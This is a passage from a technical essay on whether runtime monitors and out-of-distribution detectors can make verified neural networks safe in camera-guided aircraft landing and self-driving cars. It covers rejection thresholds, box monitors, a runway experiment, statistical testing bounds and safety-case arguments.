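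The geofence deals with only one hazard. An aircraft landing by camera could misjudge the position of the runway and crash without leaving its permitted airspace. A conventional guard against that would need another source of position, such as satellite navigation, accurate enough to reveal a dangerous error. If that source could guide the whole landing, the designers would have to explain why the aircraft needed the network. Fenn and colleagues raise the same question about any conventional backup that can do everything the network does. In collision avoidance, networks are useful because they save memory and power. In a landing system, the network might be useful because the camera is more precise, while the satellite position is accurate enough to show when the aircraft should climb away.

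On an ordinary road, the chain ends only for some hazards. Automatic emergency braking is the obvious last guard, and Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance for it is feasible within a narrow domain. But they cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against side-on collisions at junctions. Some of these systems use machine learning themselves, and sudden braking can cause a collision from behind.

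Bloomfield and Rushby mention, without endorsing it, the possibility that a small set of conventional guards could cover a long list of hazards, provided that they choose the right response every time. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. However, choosing to swerve requires knowing what is in the next lane, which may take the kind of perception that the guards were supposed to do without.

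Designers can sometimes change the operation instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on a dedicated track rather than on a road shared with cars and pedestrians. The bus would then not need sophisticated learned perception, and a conventional guard could protect it much as a geofence protects the cargo aircraft. This approach cannot provide assurance for a bus that has to share the road.

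## Does rejecting more inputs make the detector trustworthy?

Another reply to the regress objection is that safety requires every accepted input to lie in R (A ⊆ R) but doesn't require the detector to accept all of R. On this view, a crude detector is good enough if all its mistakes are false alarms, and designers who distrust a detector can always make it stricter.

If designers tighten the detector's rule and change nothing else, they never add missed departures, because the new accepted set is part of the old one. But that smaller set may still include inputs outside R, depending on what the detector measures.

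### Where erring towards rejection works

Rejecting more inputs does make an exact check trustworthy. Suppose a certificate covers intruders at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 feet, and the check's reading of the distance can differ by up to 100 feet from the number the network receives. If the check accepts only readings from 1,100 to 4,900 feet, the network's input always lies in the verified range. The designers need a limit on the calibration error but not its exact value, and the margin excludes only 5% of the range.

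Verification tools also err on the side of caution. Ruchkin and colleagues explain that a tool reports success only when it has guaranteed the property, so R may be smaller than the set of inputs on which the property holds, but never larger. The Simplex principle allows similar caution. Jackson and colleagues describe its "recovery region" as the states from which the trusted controller can always regain control. Designers who can't compute that region exactly can switch to the trusted controller at the edge of a smaller region inside it.

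In these cases the designers know where the boundary lies in the quantities that the check measures, so they know which way is inwards.

Jackson and colleagues try to create the same situation for a self-driving car's lidar. The main controller has to select lidar readings signed by the sensor and submit them as evidence that the road ahead is clear. Each reading shows an uninterrupted line from the sensor to the point of reflection. The monitor checks that the readings cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size, and refuses the action if they don't, so it never has to recognise an obstacle. In snow, the controller can select readings that passed between the flakes. The design still depends on the sensor, and on the assumption that anything smaller than the gaps between readings is harmless.

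### A stricter threshold on a score

A learned detector usually computes a score s(x) for how unusual an input x is and accepts x if s(x) is at most a threshold t. The accepted set lies in R only if every input outside R scores above t. Lowering t rejects the accepted inputs with the highest scores, which may not be the ones outside R.

Take an invented network that receives two readings of the same distance, x and y, each from 0 to 10 miles. Its certificate covers the cases in which the readings differ by at most 1 mile. The detector's designers know only that typical readings are near 5, so they score each input by whichever reading is further from 5:

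s(x, y) = max(|x − 5|, |y − 5|).

The input (9, 9) lies in R and scores 4. The input (6, 4) lies outside R, because the readings disagree by 2 miles, but scores only 1. Any threshold from 1 up to 4 therefore rejects the verified input and accepts the unverified one.

| Threshold | Accepted readings | Part of the accepted area outside R | Part of R still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 81% | 100% |
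| 3 | 2 to 8 | 69% | 58% |
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0% | 5% |

The detector becomes complete only after losing 95% of R. A check that accepted readings differing by at most 0.9 miles would also be complete and would keep 90% of R.

The designers also can't tell from the score whether 0.5 is strict enough. Suppose verification failed when both readings were between 4.9 and 5.1, which leaves a small hole in the middle of R. The inputs in the hole are the most typical, so every threshold that accepts anything accepts some of them, and a detector of this kind is complete only if it rejects every input.

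Scores in real use have the same weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They used a standard score that measures how far an image's internal values in the network are from those of the training examples. The score was higher for a dog than for an image of a familiar class only 54% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them similar internal values, and no threshold on the score could separate them well.

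The network's confidence in its own answer is another common score. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave a network trained on handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of at least 95%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in satellite-image models tested on clouded or blurred images, where confident errors made up 9.9% of the test samples and deferring the least confident cases could not catch them.

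Stricter thresholds often help on average, though sometimes only slightly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two language models gave with at least 95% confidence, about 74% of which were correct. Rejecting the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy to 77.7% for one model and 79.3% for the other.

Rejecting more inputs can make the accepted answers less accurate for some kinds of input. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines an answer's margin as its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. Rejecting every answer with confidence below τ removes the margins between −τ and τ. Suppose the margins for some group of inputs follow a bell curve centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The network is right on 31% of the group. If the detector rejects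 every answer with confidence below 1, the network is right on only 18% of the remaining inputs, because most of the confident answers in this group are wrong.

Jones and colleagues observed this in a test on hair colour in photographs, where the network had learned to rely on gender. As the threshold became stricter, accuracy rose overall but fell for the group on which the network was already worst. The number of accepted errors in that group can't have risen, since a stricter threshold only removes answers. Accuracy fell because the detector removed a larger share of the group's right answers than of its wrong ones.

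### Monitors built from the network's internal values

Researchers in formal methods have designed detectors with proved guarantees, but these may not avoid the same problems. These detectors record what happens inside the network on its training data and reject inputs that produce something new.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that uses on-off patterns. It records each neuron in a chosen layer as 1 if its value is above some threshold, often zero, and as 0 otherwise. It stores every pattern that occurs in training and raises an alarm at any other. To reduce false alarms, designers can have it accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few places.

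Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the values themselves. For each class of object, their method works as follows.

1. Run the network on the training images of that class that it classifies correctly, and record the values in a layer near the output.
2. Group similar sets of values into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of each neuron. These limits define a box.
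4. In service, accept an input only if its values fall in one of the boxes for the class that the network predicts.

In a small worked example, four training inputs give two neurons the values (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box around these values runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. It therefore includes (0.5, 0.51), although no training input produced values near that point.

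Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) extends the guarantee to inputs near the training data. For each training input, Cheng's method computes limits on the neuron values that any change of up to Δ could produce, and widens the stored set to include all values within those limits. If the monitor raises an alarm, no training input lies within Δ of the current input.

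Let T be the training inputs together with everything within Δ of them. Cheng's guarantee is T ⊆ A, whereas completeness requires A ⊆ R. The guarantee sets a minimum size for the accepted set A but no maximum, so it limits false alarms on familiar inputs but not missed departures. A monitor that accepts every input would satisfy Cheng's guarantee. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that an input whose values fall inside a box may not belong to the class the box represents.

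The monitors can still be useful. Cheng tested them on a small vehicle that steered around a laboratory track by camera. Widening the monitor cut false alarms from 0.62% of inputs to 0.125%, and it still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. But some monitors that raised no false alarms hardly ever raised any alarm.

On harder images the boxes can be barely better than chance. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, adjusted several monitors to accept 90% of the images that a network classified correctly. On small photographs in ten classes, a monitor with one typical range per neuron caught 10.8% of the network's errors on ordinary test images, about as many as rejecting a tenth of all images at random would have caught. A monitor that clustered the values before computing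 the ranges caught 21.7%, and on traffic signs it caught 50%.

A box can also serve as an exact check if designers prove a property of the box itself. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe how a tool can try to prove that no set of values in the box leads the remaining layers to an output listed as dangerous. R is then every input whose values fall in the box, which is exactly what the monitor tests, so the monitor is complete. Shrinking the box keeps it complete. The proof is also easier than one about images because it skips the early layers.

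But P can then refer only to the output, not to what is in front of the camera. If the early layers turn an image of a bend into values typical of a straight road, the network may steer straight ahead, which is not a dangerous output in itself. Designers who only want to exclude certain outputs could test the output directly.

### The runway experiment

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows what happens when designers add more rejection steps. They trained a small, fast object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed a runway or drew a wrong box. Three monitors acted in series, and a rejection by any of them was final.

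- The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of the approach cone. In service, satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply these numbers.
- The image-properties monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training images.
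- The internal-values monitor is a box monitor, built from the values behind the network's correct detections.

Dario and colleagues report three measures, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share the network gets wrong and the monitors reject. Residual hazard is the share the network gets wrong and the monitors accept. Availability cost is the share the network gets right and the monitors reject. The last column below follows from the others.

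| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and properties | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Conditions and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
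| Properties and internal values | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors halve the residual hazard, but they do it by rejecting 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the hazard to 12.0%, so only 1.5 points of the improvement come from choosing which images to reject. The accepted images are nearly as likely to contain an error as those in the original set.

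When added to the other two, the image-properties monitor rejects a further 13.1% of images. The network was wrong on 17.6% of those, which is also its error rate on the images the other two monitors had accepted. On this test, then, the extra monitor did no better than rejecting images at random.

The image-properties monitor did much better on damaged images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The image-properties monitor rejected every image with the strongest noise, on which the network was wrong 81.6% of the time. The box monitor rejected only 6% of the network's errors on those images, but 46% of its correct outputs. This is probably because the box monitor examines the values behind each box the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

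Frosted blur is the clearest case of images that cause errors but score normally on the monitor's measurements. At medium severity, the network misclassified 38.6% of the images, but their brightness, saturation, entropy and edges mostly stayed within the usual limits. The image-properties monitor rejected 19% of them, and the error rate among the images it accepted was 40.6%, slightly higher than with no monitor. Adding the box monitor raised rejections to 33% but left the error rate among accepted images at about 41%.

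Because corrupted images are rare, Dario and colleagues consider it acceptable to reject many of them. But they conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### What a rejection costs

Designers who accept a high rate of false alarms assume that the fallback can cope with them. Cheng considers false alarms on 1% of inputs unacceptable for autonomous driving. With a camera that takes ten images a second, this produces one false alarm every ten seconds on average. At 0.125%, there is still one every 80 seconds. A designer could require five alarms in a row before the car reacts, but that takes half a second, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time.

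The fallback is also safe only under certain conditions. Braking hard on a motorway for no reason is dangerous, and Jackson and colleagues call it clearly unacceptable. They also consider it problematic to hand control to a human driver, because people become less vigilant when they monitor a system that rarely requires intervention. If the detector rejects an aircraft's camera images during landing, the aircraft can climb away and try again, but each attempt uses fuel. Fog that makes the detector reject an image may also make the landing harder for the pilot who takes over.

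False alarms therefore create pressure to loosen the detector. Many published remedies do this by accepting patterns close to stored ones, widening the limits to allow for small changes, or enlarging the boxes. In one test, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms. Each of these remedies enlarges A without checking whether the additional inputs lie in R.

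Designers often choose a rejection threshold based on the availability they want. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) note in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a typical threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. They compared more careful ways to choose it in 864 experiments with 24 monitors. In 116 of these, using one common performance measure to choose the threshold led the monitor to reject every test image. Thresholds worked best when designers tuned them on examples of the problem the monitor would face, and adding examples of other problems didn't make up for lacking those. But as Dang and colleagues point out, designers who had those examples would normally use them to train the network. So designers who want to err towards rejection can't tell from familiar data how strict to make the threshold.

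### When a stricter detector raises total risk

The harm formula given earlier counts fallbacks as well as missed departures. To see the effect of a stricter threshold, consider only the inputs that it newly rejects. Let d be their share of all inputs, e the chance that the network would have done harm on one of them, and g the chance that a fallback does harm. The total changes by

d × (g − e).

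Tightening therefore lowers the risk while e is greater than g, and raises it once e is less than g. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off to Chow's 1970 work, which assigned an explicit penalty to each rejection.

The network was wrong on 17.6% of the runway images that only the image-properties monitor rejected. If one wrong box in 100 led to harm, e would be about 1 in 570. Rejecting those images would then be worthwhile if climbing away caused harm less often than that, which seems likely for an aircraft with plenty of fuel. For a car on a busy motorway, stopping suddenly might well be more dangerous than continuing.

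The formula also explains why rejecting inputs almost at random can appear to work. When a detector picks inputs at random, e is the network's average chance of doing harm. If the fallback does less harm than that, each rejection reduces the expected total. But in that case rejecting every input would reduce it most, and the designers could do without the network. A detector that chooses worse than chance can still raise the total by rejecting inputs on which the network is safer than the fallback. If the network is safer than the fallback on average, the detector has to select inputs on which the network is unusually dangerous, and making it stricter does not give it that ability.

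## Can the detector be tested independently?

Engineers can find out how often a detector misses something by giving it thousands of inputs it ought to reject and counting the ones it accepts. The testability reply to the regress objection is that this count can replace a proof of completeness. Because the detector is a separate part, engineers can test it on its own, and the chain of unproved claims ends in a measured rate.

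Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, set out the reasoning before criticising it. A car has a learned controller and a safety monitor that brakes when a crash is about to happen. Let λ be the rate at which the controller creates hazardous situations, and let c be the monitor's coverage, the share of those situations in which it prevents the accident. Then

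accident rate = λ × (1 − c).

The factor 1 − c is close to the miss rate b in the harm formula, although it also counts cases in which the monitor reacts and the car crashes anyway. Engineers estimate λ and c in separate tests, then multiply λ by 1 − c. If the controller creates a hazard once in 100,000 hours and the monitor fails on 1 hazard in 10,000, the car has an accident once in a billion hours. On this view, engineers who retrain the controller only have to remeasure λ.

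### How many tests it takes

Suppose a detector misses a share b of departures. The chance that it catches all of n independent test departures is (1 − b)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−bn) when b is small. That chance falls to 5% when bn is about 3. If the detector does catch all n, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that

b ≤ 3/n.

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 departures without a miss. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this means that if the true rate were above that bound, the chance of seeing no misses would be at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

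With one miss, the requirement rises to about 47,000 departures, and with two it rises to about 63,000. The detector also needs a true miss rate well below the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would fail the 30,000-departure test 95% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 285,000 would still fail 10% of the time.

The same rule applies to hours of operation, which is why separate tests look so attractive.

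| Claim | Test needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 accident in a billion hours, tested directly | 3 billion hours |
| Fewer than 1 hazard in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours |
| Fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 departures | 30,000 departures |

A hundred test cars could drive the 300,000 hours in 125 days. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so engineers can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

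The direct test would take too long to carry out. The figure of one in a billion comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which together make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Even odds of surviving another billion hours would therefore require around 115,000 years of failure-free testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

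### What earlier evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with the test results, but it requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors rarely have enough evidence to justify one. If they fill in the rest with convenient assumptions, those assumptions can dominate the conclusion when the tests reveal few failures or none. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only partial knowledge and finds the lowest confidence that any distribution consistent with that knowledge would give.

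Let θ be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the miss rate is at most ε. They want to claim that it is at most p, a less demanding figure. After n departures without a miss, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove gives

confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the worst case, the miss rate is either ε, the highest value consistent with the engineers' prior belief, or just above p, where it is hardest to show that the detector violates the claim.

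Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the detector misses at most 1 departure in 100,000, and they want to be 95% confident that it misses at most 1 in 10,000. The detector must then catch about 8,300 test departures without a miss. If the engineers start with 80% confidence, it must catch about 17,300. If they start with 50%, it must catch about 32,700, and the prior evidence no longer reduces the testing needed.

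Suppose the engineers also accept that the true miss rate could be as low as 1 in ten million. If the detector misses one of the 8,300 departures, the lowest justified confidence drops from 95% to about 2%. A detector that good would hardly ever miss anything in 8,300 trials, so a miss is strong evidence that the detector is bad.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar rule for operating time. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n hours without one are likely. They combine this with "bootstrapping", in which a new system needs assurance only for its first year, when few copies are in use. If those copies will run for 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and the first year's experience then supports the claim for the second. The earliest users bear the most risk. *Conservative Software Reliability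 Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future.

θ is hard to justify for a learned detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. They have in mind safety subsystems simple enough not to need machine learning. An exact check could have such a record. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence, before any testing, that a detector fitted to images misses only 1 departure in 100,000.

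### Where the test departures come from

Separate tests save time only if engineers can stage or simulate departures. In the example, the controller creates one hazard every 100,000 hours, so waiting for 30,000 of them to occur naturally would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing for accidents directly. The 3/n rule applies to service only if the staged or simulated departures match the real ones in kind and proportion.

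Suppose a detector catches all 30,000 departures in a test, but only 300 of them are images of fog. The test then shows only that the miss rate for fog is below 1%. If fog causes half of all departures in service, the limit on the overall miss rate is about 0.5%, or 50 times the 1 in 10,000 that the total number of tests seems to support. The test sets no limit on the miss rate for kinds of departure it didn't include.

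Hodge and colleagues warn that the measured performance of OOD detectors depends heavily on which outliers the testers choose. Outliers that closely resemble ordinary inputs are harder to detect, so a test that uses only wildly different ones overstates the detector's performance. Some of the most important outliers, such as situations that lead to serious accidents, are expensive and dangerous to collect. When a detector is built on a large pretrained model, the model's training data may also already include the test outliers.

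The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second records 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but if all of them show the same bank of fog, they provide little more evidence than one trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if assessors can't rule out correlation, more successes can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence, because the assessor may have to treat an ever longer run of successes as evidence that the software isn't quite good enough.

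Records from service have other gaps. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows or overrides a self-driving car's planned action. In their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor misses two hazards and raises two false alarms. That is one miss per 25,000 decisions, but if only 20 of the 50,000 called for an intervention, the monitor missed one hazard in ten.

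To classify an intervention as right or wrong, assessors also have to work out what would have happened without it, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. If a log records only that the monitor was wrong, they can't tell misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to interpret it cautiously.

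### Good scores on a different test

Many published tests measure whether a detector recognises OOD inputs, but safety depends on whether it stops the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues examined how far success at the first task implies success at the second. They paired each of three standard collections of small images with nine sets of outliers: three of unfamiliar objects, three of ordinary images that they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three of adversarial images. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios.

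They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every outlier and accepts every ordinary image. They needed no actual detector, because they already knew which images were outliers. The simulated detector did best on unfamiliar objects, where it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The median was lower for altered and adversarial images. The errors it missed were mistakes on ordinary images, all of which it accepts.

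The share of errors a detector catches also depends on how common outliers are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and on every image of an unfamiliar object. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 1% of the images in service show unfamiliar objects, the same detector catches about 17% of the errors.

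Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors across all 54 scenarios, and the detectors ranked differently on the two tests. Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it did not stand out at recognising outliers. An engineer who chose a detector by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. Building a simple box monitor without the training images that the network got wrong was an easy change, and it raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with no noticeable increase in unnecessary rejections.

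Hodge and colleagues object more generally to treating accuracy as a measure of safety. Some researchers treat "OOD" and "unsafe" as the same thing, although a system can handle an unfamiliar input safely and fail on a familiar one. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. They add that a low rate of misses matters more for safety than a high AUC, which measures only ranking. Suppose 99% of departures score as more unusual than every acceptable input, and the other 1% score as more typical. The AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that accepts even one acceptable input also accepts that 1%. The detector therefore misses at least 1 departure in 100, a hundred times the rate in the earlier example.

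### A safer controller in a less safe car

A detector's miss rate can change when the network changes, so even a perfectly measured rate may not be the right number to multiply. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in a simulated car whose controller learned to drive by trial and error. They saved the controller at five checkpoints during training and kept the safety monitor the same throughout. The monitor used lidar and conventional code to track objects, estimate how fast the car was approaching them, and brake if the car was too close to stop safely.

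They tested every checkpoint on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the harder levels doubled one or both. Each test had two stages.

1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and the simulator recorded the run.
2. The simulator replayed the run with the monitor watching. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and any earlier alert counted as a false alarm.

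The replay matters because a false alarm early in a run could slow the car and keep it from reaching the situation where it had crashed. The design also allowed the monitor to prevent crashes but never cause them, although sudden braking can cause crashes on a real road.

The results at the default level were as follows.

| Checkpoint | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
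|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

From the second checkpoint to the fifth, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the crash rate with the monitor, averaged over all four levels, rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. An engineer who measured coverage at the second checkpoint and assumed that it stayed constant would have predicted 0.107, an underestimate of 39%. The monitor still reduced crashes at every checkpoint.

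Over 100 km, the second controller would have crashed 60.3 times on average without the monitor, which prevented 44.9 of those crashes and left 15.4. The fifth would have crashed 41.8 times, of which the monitor prevented 24.4 and left 17.4. Training had therefore reduced the crashes that the monitor could already prevent by about 20, while increasing the remaining crashes by two.

Terrosi and colleagues present this only as proof that the effect can exist, and don't claim that it is common or rare. Their car was far less safe than any real one, crashing every few kilometres even after the last checkpoint. There seems to be no published replication. The experiment still refutes any argument based on the assumption that coverage can't fall when the controller improves.

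### Why coverage depends on the controller

The multiplication goes wrong because hazards come in different types. If the controller creates hazards of type i at rate λᵢ and the monitor's coverage of that type is cᵢ, then

accident rate = the sum over all types of λᵢ × (1 − cᵢ).

The single coverage figure c is an average of the cᵢ, weighted by how often this controller creates each type of hazard, so it depends on both the controller and the monitor. If training made every type rarer and left each cᵢ unchanged, accidents could only fall. In the simulation they rose, so either the monitor became worse at handling some type, or at least one type that it handles badly became more common. The bound for a possibly perfect channel avoids this problem, because a perfect monitor covers every type.

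Engineers could measure λᵢ and cᵢ separately for each type, but only for the types on their list. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that a guard and the system it protects fail independently, although testing can support modest confidence or reveal signs of dependence. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian beneath a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included that situation, and they add that such difficult cases don't seem to become rarer as engineers consider more of them.

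Terrosi and colleagues' monitor watched for imminent crashes, not for inputs leaving R, so its coverage doesn't measure b. How far the result applies to other detectors depends on what they use. If a detector uses only the current input and R stays fixed, retraining the network doesn't change whether the detector accepts a given input. But the network's actions affect which inputs come next. A car that learns to follow other vehicles more closely will encounter a different mix of departures, and the miss rate may change with the mix. Retraining can also change s, the chance that a missed departure does harm. If the detector uses the network's internal values, retraining can also change whether it accepts a given input.

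### What the tests can support

Within these limits, testing can support a claim such as "this version of the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 departures, drawn by a stated procedure from a stated list of conditions". Bloomfield and Rushby warn that valid statistical evidence is hard to obtain even for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because testers must select cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, reproduce the real environment, and judge every result correctly.

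No number of sampled successes can establish that a detector is complete, but a single miss shows that it isn't. Finding a miss by the runway detector would take very little testing, because R is so small that nearly all ordinary runway images are departures from it, and an OOD detector fitted to such images would accept most of them. Its miss rate relative to R would be close to 100%. Engineers might still show that the detector catches most of the network's errors in fog, but evidence about errors would not extend the certificate.

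Retraining makes the old evidence less relevant, even if it makes the network better. Zhao and colleagues say a constant accident rate is at best a first approximation while the learned part of a car is changing, because the changes affect which failures the safety subsystem has to catch. They extend conservative Bayesian inference to use partial knowledge of how the accident rate before a change relates to the rate after it. Salako and Muhammad cite later work that applies old evidence to a new version by assuming the change was an improvement. Given the simulated car's results, engineers would need to justify that assumption for the whole car, not just its controller.

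Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and its monitor together after every change to the network. Replaying recorded runs can reduce the work, but a new controller will act differently and create situations that the old recordings don't contain. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guérin and colleagues measure safety gain relative to one network, so a gain measured before retraining applies only to the old network.

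An exact check needs less new evidence when the network changes. If its code and stored limits stay the same, it still recognises the old region perfectly. But the certificate was a proof about the old network, so engineers have to verify the new network over that region before the check's acceptance guarantees anything about the new network's output.

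## What must a safety case still defend?

A developer who has verified a network over R and tested its detector still can't conclude that the aircraft or car is safe, because safety also depends on the sensors, the fallback, the weather and the next software update. The table lists the residual claims, which a safety case must still defend even if the certificate is correct and the detector works as tested.

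| Residual claim | Evidence that can support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The certified property P is enough for safety | Simulations of the whole system with outputs that barely satisfy P | An accident that follows from an output satisfying P |
| Accepted inputs lie in R, or fall outside it at a bounded rate | A proof for an exact check; for a learned detector, tests on departures sampled as they occur in service | One missed departure, if the claim is completeness; an untested kind of departure, if it is a rate |
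| The detector's inputs reflect the world | Calibration records and agreement between independent sensors | A faulty or corrupted sensor whose readings look normal |
| Rejection comes early enough | Limits on computing time, compared with the time the fallback needs | A state in which the alarm arrives too late for the fallback to work |
| The fallback is safe wherever the detector may invoke it | Proofs or trials that start from those states | A condition, such as fog, that triggers the rejection and also makes the fallback dangerous |
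| Departures are as rare as assumed | Weather and traffic records, then records from service | Operators who take more risks because they trust the detector |
| The detector and the network don't fail together | Joint tests on the same inputs; separate sensors and data | A shared cause that misleads both |
| The evidence survives retraining and changes of environment | Repeated proofs and tests for each new version, and checks for changes in the surroundings | An update or a rebuilt airport that nobody reassessed |

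Most of these claims limit a quantity in the harm formula, such as q (how often departures occur) or g (how often a fallback does harm). The formula also assumes that P prevents harm whenever the input lies in R, which can be false even if every proof is correct. The runway certificates require the predicted and true boxes to overlap by at least 0.5. A predicted box of the right size but shifted left by a third of its width only just meets this requirement. If the runway is 45 metres wide and the aircraft approaches from straight ahead, steering for the middle of that box would take it 15 metres off the centre line.

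Timing is just as specific to the system. The runway detector's operating conditions extend to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, or about 150 metres. An airliner flying at 70 metres per second covers that distance in about two seconds. Waiting half a second for five rejected images in a row would take about a quarter of that time.

### An argument tree for the runway detector

The argument tree below shows how these claims combine for a landing system with the three monitors from the runway experiment. In this system, the aircraft climbs away after a rejection. Each leaf is labelled with the kind of support its claim could have: a proof, a measurement or expert judgement.

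Top claim: camera-guided approaches cause harm no more often than a stated target rate.

- When the monitors accept an image, the network's box is good enough to steer by.
  - If the image lies in R, the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 0.5 (proved).
  - An overlap of 0.5 is enough to steer by (judged).
  - If the image lies outside R, the box is dangerously wrong no more often than a stated rate (measured).
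  - The camera and the navigation sensors are accurate (measured).
- When the monitors reject an image, the aircraft gets away safely.
  - The rejection arrives while the aircraft can still climb away (measured).
  - Climbing away is safe from every point in the approach cone (judged).
  - Rejections are rare enough that the aircraft has fuel to try again (measured).
- The measured rates hold in service.
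  - Difficult images are no more common than in the tests (judged).
  - The tests included the conditions that mislead the network and the monitors together (judged).
  - The aircraft carries the versions that the engineers verified and tested (measured).
  - Airports haven't changed since the tests in any way that matters (judged).
- Nothing else about the system can cause harm (judged).

Only one of the twelve leaves is a proof, and removing it would hardly weaken the case. Nearly every image that the monitors accept lies outside R, so the argument that accepted images are safe depends on a measured error rate. In the runway experiment, 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors produced a wrong output, so the case fails unless very few of those errors are dangerous.

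In the same tree for a safety net, the leaf about inputs outside R would disappear, because a proof would show that every input the network handles lies in R. The leaves about sensors, fallback and changes in service would remain.

### Recording doubts

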